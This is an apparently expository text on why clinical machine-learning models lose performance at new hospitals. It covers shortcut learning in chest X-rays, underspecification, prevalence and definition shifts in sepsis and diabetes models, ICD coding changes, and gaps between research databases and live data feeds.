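Some shortcuts are signs that a doctor has already suspected or treated the disease. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicts cancer well in old photographs, but a model that helps doctors decide which spots are suspicious has to work before anyone draws on the skin. Chest drains cause the same problem in X-rays of collapsed lungs. *Detecting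 Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that, in experiments on two large public collections, performance fell when the researchers left out images with drains.

External validation may not catch this kind of shortcut, because doctors everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could do well at every hospital that tests it on old images and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, the ones it is supposed to find.

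Developers can remove a shortcut once they know about it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes training a pneumonia model so that its output carried no information about the direction of the X-ray beam, which improved its results at an outside hospital. Radiologists can also mark where the disease is instead of only labelling the whole image. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that this reduced shortcut learning and helped most on external data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that the hospital an image came from does not reveal the diagnosis.

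Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to find. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and test whether it separates positive from negative images. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection built by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three had supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, where the problem probably came from pairing them with negatives collected separately. Combining a collection that has no shortcuts with another can therefore create one.

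Researchers were still building tools for this problem in 2025. One is AutoQC, software that checks chest X-rays before anyone trains a model on them. The paper describing it, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, warns that more data doesn't necessarily help. More images from the same two mismatched hospitals would only train a model further to tell the hospitals apart.

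### Age, sex and race

Neural networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists can, and a diagnostic model may use these as shortcuts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each model predicted either one of three conditions or "no finding", meaning the X-ray looked normal. To measure how much information about age, for example, a model's learned features contained, the team kept those features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict age from them.

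The more a model had learned about which group patients belonged to, the more its rate of missed illness tended to differ between groups. For "no finding" and age, the correlation was 0.82. The largest differences between age groups were about 30 percentage points. The correlation is what we would expect if many of the models were using a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that they were, because a network can contain information about age without using it.

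Yang and colleagues then tried training methods designed to remove these shortcuts. On held-out Boston images, several methods eliminated most of the difference between groups with little loss of AUROC. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. The researchers compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of finding and patient group. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

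In one example, a model trained at Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate there. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The models that were fairest at new hospitals were often those that had learned the least about patients' demographics. Developers can measure how much a model has learned about demographics before it is used at another hospital.

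### Equal scores, different models

A model can also fail elsewhere even when using a shortcut would not raise its test score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good test scores.

Suppose a model uses two measurements of a patient's breathing rate, x₁ from a nurse and x₂ from a bedside monitor, which always agree in the development data. It combines them as w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal, every value of w gives the same predictions and the same test score. At a second hospital, the monitors often lose contact and x₂ is unreliable. A model with w = 0 fails there because it uses only x₂, while a model with w = 1 uses only x₁ and works as before. More test cases from the first hospital would not have shown which model would fail.

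In the two-hospital example, the wrong model scored higher on the test set. With underspecification, models that would perform differently elsewhere score about the same on the test set, and which one training produces depends on accidents such as the random numbers it starts from. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with 10 copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, which differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied more on 287 photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set of 3,712, and the smaller number of photographs could not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

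A similar experiment with a model for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The accuracy of the copies varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the difference for most skin types.

Models that use patient records can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions had similar test scores, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point scale suited to rare events. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test that most patients have in the morning, but patients who need closer watching are also tested at other times. The hour of the blood test therefore partly reflects how worried the staff are, and another hospital may schedule these tests differently.

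The team moved every record in the test data to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions of the model. Two versions that differed only in their random starting values changed their decisions mostly for different patients. Part of the fall was to be expected, because kidney function varies over the day and the changes therefore removed some medical information. But in a preliminary test, a version trained without any time stamps did just as well on the original test set. The developers could have removed the model's reliance on timing patterns specific to one health system without lowering its score.

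### Does the higher score still pick the better model?

A hospital choosing between models needs to know what level of performance to expect, such as how many cases a model will miss, as well as which model is best. If all the models lose accuracy in a new place, the one with the highest test score may still be the best, but even a reliable ranking doesn't show how well that model will perform there.

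There is good evidence for the claim outside medicine. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, the models scored lower but kept almost the same order. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern across many more kinds of data, using over 3,000 trained models. They often found that accuracy elsewhere followed a simple formula:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

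The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The constants a and b are the same for every model but depend on the change of setting. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, for instance, models with 95%, 90% and 80% accuracy in the original setting would fall to about 88%, 82% and 72% in the new one, but their ranking would stay the same.

The closeness of the fit, R², would be 1 if every model fell exactly on the line.

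| Test at home | Test elsewhere | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.54 for others |
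| Tissue slides from several hospitals | Slides from a new hospital | No clear line |

The last row, Camelyon17, is the medical dataset. It contains small images of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the model has to decide whether each image shows tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. This variation remained when each model's results were averaged over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to make models less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

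Miller and colleagues offer a theory of when to expect a line. They assume that each image consists of thousands of measurements, and that moving to a new place weakens the signal, increases the noise and shifts the measurements in a random direction. With so many measurements, a random shift is almost unrelated to the ones any model relies on, so no model suffers much more than another. The slope a is then the factor by which the signal shrinks divided by the factor by which the noise grows. The theory covers only simple data and models, but it suggests why shortcuts are an exception. Moving to a new hospital removes features that only some models depend on, so those models suffer more.

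*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the relationship can even reverse. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data can be less accurate elsewhere if the training data contain both wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Both are common in medicine, where software often extracts the labels from doctors' reports. The order of Zech and colleagues' five pneumonia models reversed in Indiana, but the cause there was a difference in disease rates between the training hospitals. Each model also had its own pooled test set, so the results don't show what would happen if a hospital compared models on the same test cases.

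Yang and colleagues provide the best medical evidence for trusting the ranking. For all 16 combinations of finding and patient group, a model's AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with its AUROC on X-rays from elsewhere. All the Boston data came from one hospital, so the models could not gain from telling hospitals apart. The 3,456 models also varied in training method and settings. A strong correlation would be easier to obtain if some of them were plainly weak.

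A trend fitted across both good and bad models is of little use for predicting how two good ones will differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard ImageNet model from different random starting points. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not detectably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. These results are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues, who compared models of widely different quality.

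If one model has an AUROC of 0.90 and another 0.70 on the same test set from a single hospital, the first is probably better at other hospitals too. But the models on a hospital's shortlist are likely to have similar scores. A lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that a model is better even at the hospital that supplied the test set, and almost no evidence that it will do better at a new one. If the test set pools hospitals with very different disease rates, even a large lead may arise because the model recognises which hospital each patient came from, so the developers should report the AUROC within each hospital.

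Where the line does hold, it may also help estimate how accurate a model will be at a new hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that in those cases, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows nearly the same line as their accuracy. A hospital can measure agreement on its own patients before it has any confirmed diagnoses, and use it to estimate how far accuracy will fall. But the hospital can't assume this method will work on its data, and it doesn't work on data like the Camelyon17 slides, where accuracy doesn't follow a line.

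## What happens when a disease becomes rarer, commoner or differently defined?

A test-set score also depends on how many of the test patients had the disease and on what counted as having it. A change in either is called label drift. A hospital can sometimes correct for a change in prevalence with simple arithmetic. A change in definition is harder to handle, because the developers built the model to predict the disease as it was previously defined.

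### The same model at 20% and 2% prevalence

Suppose developers test a model in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have a disease, and find a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A general practice then uses it on patients of whom only 2% have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 1,000 patients in each place would give these results:

| | Clinic (20%) | General practice (2%) |
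|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 160 | 16 |
| False negatives | 40 | 4 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| True negatives | 720 | 882 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 90% |

The model is right more often about people without the disease than about people with it, so its accuracy rises when the disease is rarer. But a larger share of its alarms are then false. The clinic had one false alarm for every two correct ones, while the practice has about six false alarms for every correct one. The AUROC would not reveal this change either, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

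An outcome can also become more common. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. Its AUROC was 0.856 before COVID-19 and 0.826 during the pandemic. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* notes that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose at the same time, and attributes the changes to a shift in the outcome. The AUPRC is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. A model that ranked patients at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so the AUPRC can rise with prevalence even when the model ranks patients less accurately.

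### Correcting the predicted risks

Prevalence also affects the risk a model should give each patient. The correction is easiest to derive with odds, p / (1 − p), so that a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. If π is the prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the odds for a patient with inputs x:

odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × π / (1 − π)

The ratio in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common these inputs are among patients with the disease than among those without it. If it is the same in both places, only the last term changes, and so:

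new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A fall in prevalence from 20% to 2% multiplies the odds of disease by 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.082. A predicted risk of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.667, which fall to 0.054, or a risk of about 5%.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. Leaving it out matters most for thresholds. An alarm set at an uncorrected risk of 10% would flag patients whose real risk was as low as 0.9%. To flag only those with a real risk of at least 10%, the practice would have to set the uncorrected threshold at 58%.

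Developers sometimes create a prevalence shift themselves. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained each model on five patients without the condition for every patient with it, a prevalence of 17%. Only 1% to 2% of the hospitals' patients had sepsis or delirium. The raw predictions were too high, and recalibration brought them closer to the observed rates.

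*External validation and clinical utility of prognostic prediction models for gestational diabetes* tested 12 models on 5,260 pregnant women in the Netherlands, 2.4% of whom developed diabetes in pregnancy. The AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, and nearly all the models overestimated the risk. Recalibration improved most models' predictions. The models may have overestimated risk because they were developed where the disease was more common, but other differences between the groups of women could have the same effect.

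The correction requires the new prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, a hospital can calculate it from the share of patients who set off the alarm, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. In the example, that share is 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, so a practice where the alarm sounds for 11.4% of patients has a prevalence of 2%.

### When cases are milder as well as rarer

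This arithmetic assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, as do patients without it, so P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. That assumption is often false, because general practices see many patients at an earlier stage than specialist clinics do.

Suppose that the findings for which the model predicts a 40% risk occur in 11% of severe cases, 2% of mild cases and 3% of people without the disease. Two thirds of the clinic's cases are severe, so 8% of its cases have these findings. Among 10,000 patients at the clinic, that is 160 with the disease and 240 without it, and the 40% is correct. Now suppose that all the cases in the general practice are mild:

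| Among 10,000 patients in the practice | With the findings and the disease | With the findings but not the disease | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| If cases were as severe as at the clinic | 16 | 294 | 5.2% |
| If all cases are mild | 4 | 294 | 1.3% |

The odds correction gives 5.2%, four times the real risk. The model will also miss more cases, because findings typical of severe disease are rarer in mild disease.

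A test's sensitivity and specificity can change when it is used on a different mix of patients, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the borderline between having and not having a disease. A test moved to a setting with less disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity. In their hypothetical example, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on ear, nose and throat clinic patients and orthopaedic patients, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. A doctor who correctly put the prevalence among their patients at 10% would calculate a PPV of 78% from the first pair of figures and 50% from the second.

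Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. If that held as prevalence dropped from 20% to 2%, the general practice in the first example would have about 10 to 80 false alarms instead of 98, but it would probably also miss more cases.

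The spectrum effect also undermines estimates of prevalence based on the share of positive results. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* examined two recommended ways of detecting somatic symptom disorder, in which physical symptoms cause excessive distress. The two methods flagged 9% and 23% of the same primary care patients. The published sensitivity and specificity, which came from settings where the disorder was common, did not fit the 9% result and only partly fitted the 23% result.

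An AI tool's output can also vary with the severity of disease. In a prospective observational study of a chest X-ray tool at 12 US hospitals, the median COVID-19 score was 0.2 for severe cases, 0.1 for mild or moderate cases and 0.0 for patients without the disease.

Changes among the patients who don't have the disease matter as well. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They had trained it on about 250,000 of the system's own hospital visits from early 2023, and they tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Its performance depended heavily on how urgently patients needed care when they arrived:

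| Urgency on arrival | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

A change in prevalence alone would have left the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC fell similarly from the emergency department to the wards to intensive care, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to patients becoming more alike. In intensive care, many patients without sepsis also have abnormal vital signs or failing organs, so they are harder to distinguish from patients with sepsis. The AUPRC rises with urgency mainly because sepsis is more common. In the most urgent group, the AUPRC is less than twice what random ranking would achieve, compared with about eight times in the "urgent" group.

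The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Many of them were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should therefore expect an AUROC below 0.89.

### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues wanted to find out how much the score depends on the definition of sepsis. No single test identifies the condition, so researchers infer it from signs of infection and failing organs. The team scored the model against three official definitions:

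- **Sepsis-3** is the usual choice in research and the one on which they had trained the model. Its clock starts when staff take a culture to look for infection or give antibiotics.
- **SEP-1** is the basis for quality reporting by US hospitals. Its clock starts when a patient has organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate.
- **The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE)** is a public health definition for tracking sepsis. It requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

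| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC divided by share of visits with sepsis | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| PPV at a threshold balancing sensitivity and specificity | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Average calibration error | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

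The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, but precision (PPV) was highest for Sepsis-3. This is mainly because more than twice as many visits meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alarm is more likely to be correct. Dividing the AUPRC by the share of visits with sepsis ranks the definitions in the same order as the AUROC does.

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it had not learned. One likely reason is that SEP-1 selects patients with clearly abnormal vital signs, which are among the model's inputs. The model also had more time to raise an alarm before sepsis began, because the median onset was 5.8 hours after arrival under SEP-1, compared with 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 under ASE.

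Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for Sepsis-3 at the three health systems where it developed this version, so the score held up in live use. Dutta and colleagues suggest that training on local patients may explain this. The AUROC barely changed under any definition of sepsis when they counted only predictions made before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But for Sepsis-3, it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

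The alarms would still have burdened staff. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of those with sepsis, but staff would have had to check nearly nine patients to find one who developed it. The positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

Even researchers who agree on the Sepsis-3 criteria can disagree about when sepsis begins. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) compared three definitions of onset used in published work: when the organs deteriorate, when doctors suspect infection, and whichever comes first. They trained three kinds of model on each definition, using intensive care records from Boston.

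| AUROC | Organs deteriorate | Doctors suspect infection | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The worst model on the easiest reading of the sepsis definition (0.844) scored higher than the best model on the hardest (0.829). Much of the difference came from which patients were included. Cohen and colleagues left out patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, so each reading excluded different patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three readings, the survival model still scored higher on the second reading than on the third, but the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 1.5.

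### New diagnosis codes

In October 2015, US hospitals replaced the ninth edition of the international diagnosis codes, ICD-9, with the much more detailed ICD-10. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied insurance claims for more than 18 million people. They found that the recorded frequency of some groups of diagnoses immediately rose or fell by 20% or more, a change too large and sudden to reflect people's actual health.

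A change in coding alters the definition of the outcome if codes define it, or the information the model receives about the same patients if codes are inputs. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on inputs in *AI Gone Astray*. They built sepsis models from intensive care records at Beth Israel Deaconess, using inputs similar to those of Epic's model. They trained the models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on data from later years.

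| Model | Diagnosis codes among the inputs? | AUROC in 2008–2010 | AUROC in 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Neural network | No | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.715 | 0.633 |

The neural network had learned only ICD-9 codes and couldn't use the new ones. Losing that information can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained without codes did much better. The missing codes probably made patients appear to have no chronic illnesses, which distorted the model's predictions. Logistic regression, a simpler method, lost about 0.08 with or without codes. When the team split patients from all the years at random, the network with codes scored 0.787, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

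The outcome had also shifted, although its definition had not changed. The Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on when staff take samples to look for infection. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12.

Translating old codes into new ones may not solve the problem. Fernández-Narro and colleagues grouped the old and new codes into the same broad chapters before training their models to predict death in hospital. The models still did best when the training and test years were both before or both after the switch. The death rate had stayed stable, so prevalence shift doesn't explain the difference.

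Models trained on ICD-10 codes predict about as well as models trained on ICD-9 codes. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* fitted separate models of death after a heart attack to each edition, and all had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.83. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* reports AUROCs of 0.788 for an ICD-10 model of death in heart patients and 0.784 for an ICD-9 model. The danger comes from using a model trained on one edition on data coded in the other, and retraining can remove it.

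### New tests and new criteria

The definition of a disease can also change when doctors adopt another laboratory test. Doctors can diagnose type 2 diabetes from fasting blood sugar (glucose) or from HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. *HbA1c comparable to fasting glucose in the external validation* checked several diabetes risk models in Black South Africans against both tests. The African Diabetes Risk Score overestimated risk in high-risk people when diabetes was defined by fasting glucose, but underestimated it at every risk level when diabetes was defined by HbA1c. A clinic that switched tests would need to recalibrate the score, and the odds correction would not be enough because the error differs between high-risk and low-risk people.

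Doctors can also change the threshold for diagnosing a disease while using the same test. An international panel proposed new criteria for diabetes in pregnancy with lower thresholds, under which some women previously classed as healthy would be diagnosed with the condition. *Performance of early risk assessment tools* tested 15 published models for this condition. The best had an AUROC of 0.77, but most were poorly calibrated, and the study cites changing diagnostic criteria as a likely contributor. It didn't test the models on the same women under both the old and new criteria, so it can't separate the effect of the change from other differences.

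### Labels taken from billing codes

Developers often use billing codes as labels because every hospital has them. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, such as anaemia and kidney injury, at hospitals in Toronto and California. On average, the codes had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98%. Potassium was above the normal range in 9.2% of admissions at the Toronto children's hospital and 6.5% at the Californian one, but the codes recorded high potassium in 0.1% and 1.4% respectively, which made it appear more common at the Californian hospital.

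Labels this incomplete can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and codes with the average sensitivity and specificity mark 20 of them and 18 of the other 900. A perfect model would flag those 100 patients and no others. Scored against the codes, it would have a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 53%.

Judging a model by diagnosis codes can also make it look better than it is. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found higher pooled performance for models judged by diagnosis codes than for those judged by Sepsis-3. It argues that predicting sepsis under each definition is a different task, because codes correspond more closely to sepsis that doctors later confirmed, while Sepsis-3 is closer to the early physical signs. According to Dutta and colleagues, the first version of Epic's sepsis model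 had an AUROC of 0.83 in a study that used codes and 0.63 in one that used a SEP-1-based definition, though the patients differed too.

Code-based labels may also be less stable over time. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took their sepsis and delirium labels from discharge codes and their kidney injury labels from laboratory criteria. AUROC stayed steady for all three conditions, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other. Calibration for kidney injury did not shift, even when the researchers reduced the number of patients or the share with the condition to match the other two conditions. The researchers suspect that coding habits changed, but did not test this. The shifts were too small to detectably change net benefit.

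At one of the hospitals, recorded delirium also became much more common over the years, while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise and treat it. The team discarded the early records because many cases had probably gone unlabelled. If a hospital interpreted such a rise as a prevalence shift, the odds correction would raise every patient's predicted risk, even if patients were no more likely to become delirious. To find out whether delirium itself or only its recording had changed, staff would have to apply the same clinical criteria to a sample of records from both periods.

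## Why do live data differ from research data on the same patients?

A model can do worse in live use even if the patients, the disease and its definition are the same as in the test data. Developers usually test on a research database, which holds each patient's record after staff have completed and corrected it. A live model uses the data available when it runs. A difference between the research data and the live data for the same patients is called a data-feed shift. It is easiest to follow in written records, but it can also affect image models, for example when a clinic's photographs are poorer than the research images.

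### How a hospital builds a research database

Hospitals copy their records into a separate database for research, because large queries could slow down the system that doctors and nurses use. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital does this. Every night, software copies most of the record system's data into a second database. Another program then reorganises the data and loads them into the research database. An entry usually takes between a day and a week to arrive. Staff keep changing records after that, mostly within 30 days of discharge, as they add late measurements, correct mistakes and settle the billing codes.

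Daily warnings can't depend on data that take a week to arrive, so the Michigan team built a separate feed for current medications, vital signs and locations, with a delay of less than eight hours. Data on patients' earlier admissions still came from the research database. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* describes a live feed at UCLA that updates the list of surgical patients every 15 minutes but the clinical data only every six hours.

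Someone also has to match each input in the research data to a field in the live system, and the right field isn't always obvious. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes one project with about ten variables for blood pressure and two systems that recorded patients' locations. In another project, prescriptions weren't available in real time, so doctors had to enter them on a form.

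### One patient's record at 8 a.m.

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital on Monday evening with a suspected infection, and at 8 a.m. on Tuesday a model estimates her risk of deterioration. Months later, a researcher tries to reconstruct the data available at that moment by selecting every entry in her record dated before 8 a.m. that Tuesday.

| Item | Live feed at 8 a.m. | Research database, for 8 a.m. | Why they differ |
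|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Empty | 88/52 | The nurse measured it at 7:40 and typed it in at 9:15, with the earlier time |
| White cell count | 15.2 | 15.2, marked "high" | The laboratory system added the mark that afternoon |
| Blood culture | Pending | Positive | The laboratory filed Wednesday's result under the time of the sample |
| Antibiotic | Seven-day course | One-day course | The doctor switched drugs at noon, which overwrote the end date |
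| Type of stay | Observation | Inpatient | Staff reclassified the whole stay on Wednesday |
| Diagnosis | Empty | Sepsis | Coders added it after she went home |

The culture result and the diagnosis are leakage, because nobody knew them at 8 a.m. The nurse knew the blood pressure, but the model had no access to it. Selecting entries by the time the computer stored them, as Ramadan and colleagues advise, would remove all three. It would not recover the original seven-day course unless the system had kept the old value.

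One empty field can decide whether an alarm sounds. Suppose low blood pressure adds 1.2 to the model's log-odds, and the rest of the woman's record gives a risk of 10%. Including her blood pressure raises the predicted risk to 27%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, the model flags her in the retrospective test but not on the ward, where the reading hasn't been entered yet. A model may also have learned to associate missing tests with lower risk, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well. Her predicted risk could then fall further while a test result is late.

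The effect of incomplete data depends on the outcome being predicted. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* compared scores calculated about four hours after arrival with scores based on the best data available afterwards. The early scores' AUROC was only trivially lower for readmission. The drop was somewhat larger for death in hospital, but the developers considered it acceptable.

### Separating the feed from the passage of time

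If a model scores 0.80 on last year's database and 0.75 on this year's live feed, the drop could come from the change in year or the change in data source. Ötles and colleagues found a way to separate the two effects. Their model, a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, estimated each adult inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. It was trained on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017.

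The team ran the model silently from July 2020 to June 2021. They later extracted the same patients' data for the same period from the research database and scored the model again. This gave them the middle term they needed:

total gap = time gap + data-feed gap

time gap = earlier year's database score − live year's database score

data-feed gap = live year's database score − live score

| | 2019–20, database | 2020–21, database | 2020–21, live feed | Time gap | Data-feed gap |
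|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

The signs in the Brier row are reversed so that a positive gap always means worse performance.

When run on database records for both years, the model ranked patients slightly better in the live year than in the year before, so the whole fall in AUROC came from the live data feed. Ötles and colleagues suspect the ranking improved because precautions against COVID-19 prevented some of the infections that were hardest to predict.

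The total AUROC gap was 0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so it could easily be zero. Only 188 of the 26,864 live admissions led to the infection. The data-feed gap wasn't statistically significant either, but the analysis probably overstated the uncertainty in that gap, because the team resampled the database records and the live records separately, although both described the same patients. Resampling the same patients in both would have removed much of the chance variation.

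Time was the larger cause of the difference in Brier score. The team scored each patient's highest daily risk, and since over 99% of patients stayed free of the infection, a Brier score of 0.163 implies that these peak risks were typically around 40%. Giving every patient a risk of 0.7%, the actual infection rate, would have scored about 0.007. The peak risks were far too high to use as probabilities in either year and rose further in the second, so the paper's description of the model's calibration as fair is hard to accept. With the alarm threshold fixed, PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so staff acting on the alarms would have had to check about 38 patients per infection instead of 28.

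### Tracing the loss to medication histories

Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the feed and the database on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Many of these differences hardly mattered, because the model gives some inputs very little weight. To find the ones that did, Ötles and colleagues used a feature swap, in which they replaced one group of inputs in the live data with the database's values for the same patients and days, then recalculated the AUROC. If it rose, the live version of those inputs had been hurting performance.

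They did this with data from 10 July to 21 December 2020, when the live AUROC was 0.769:

| Inputs taken from the database | AUROC after the swap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications in earlier admissions | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current admission | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
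| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Using the database's vital signs made the score slightly worse, so changes of about 0.003 are probably noise. Only the medication history had a clearly larger effect. Records of recent admissions might not have reached the research database yet, so the team had to fill the gap from the live tables. They also identified earlier inpatient stays by a code that staff can change afterwards. Both could make the medication history differ between the two sources, even though the drugs a patient took last month shouldn't change.

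Some problems were easier to fix. The two data pipelines received the same patient locations but processed them differently. Using the same code for both would prevent this. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so the team used records of doses given instead, which arrive later but change less.

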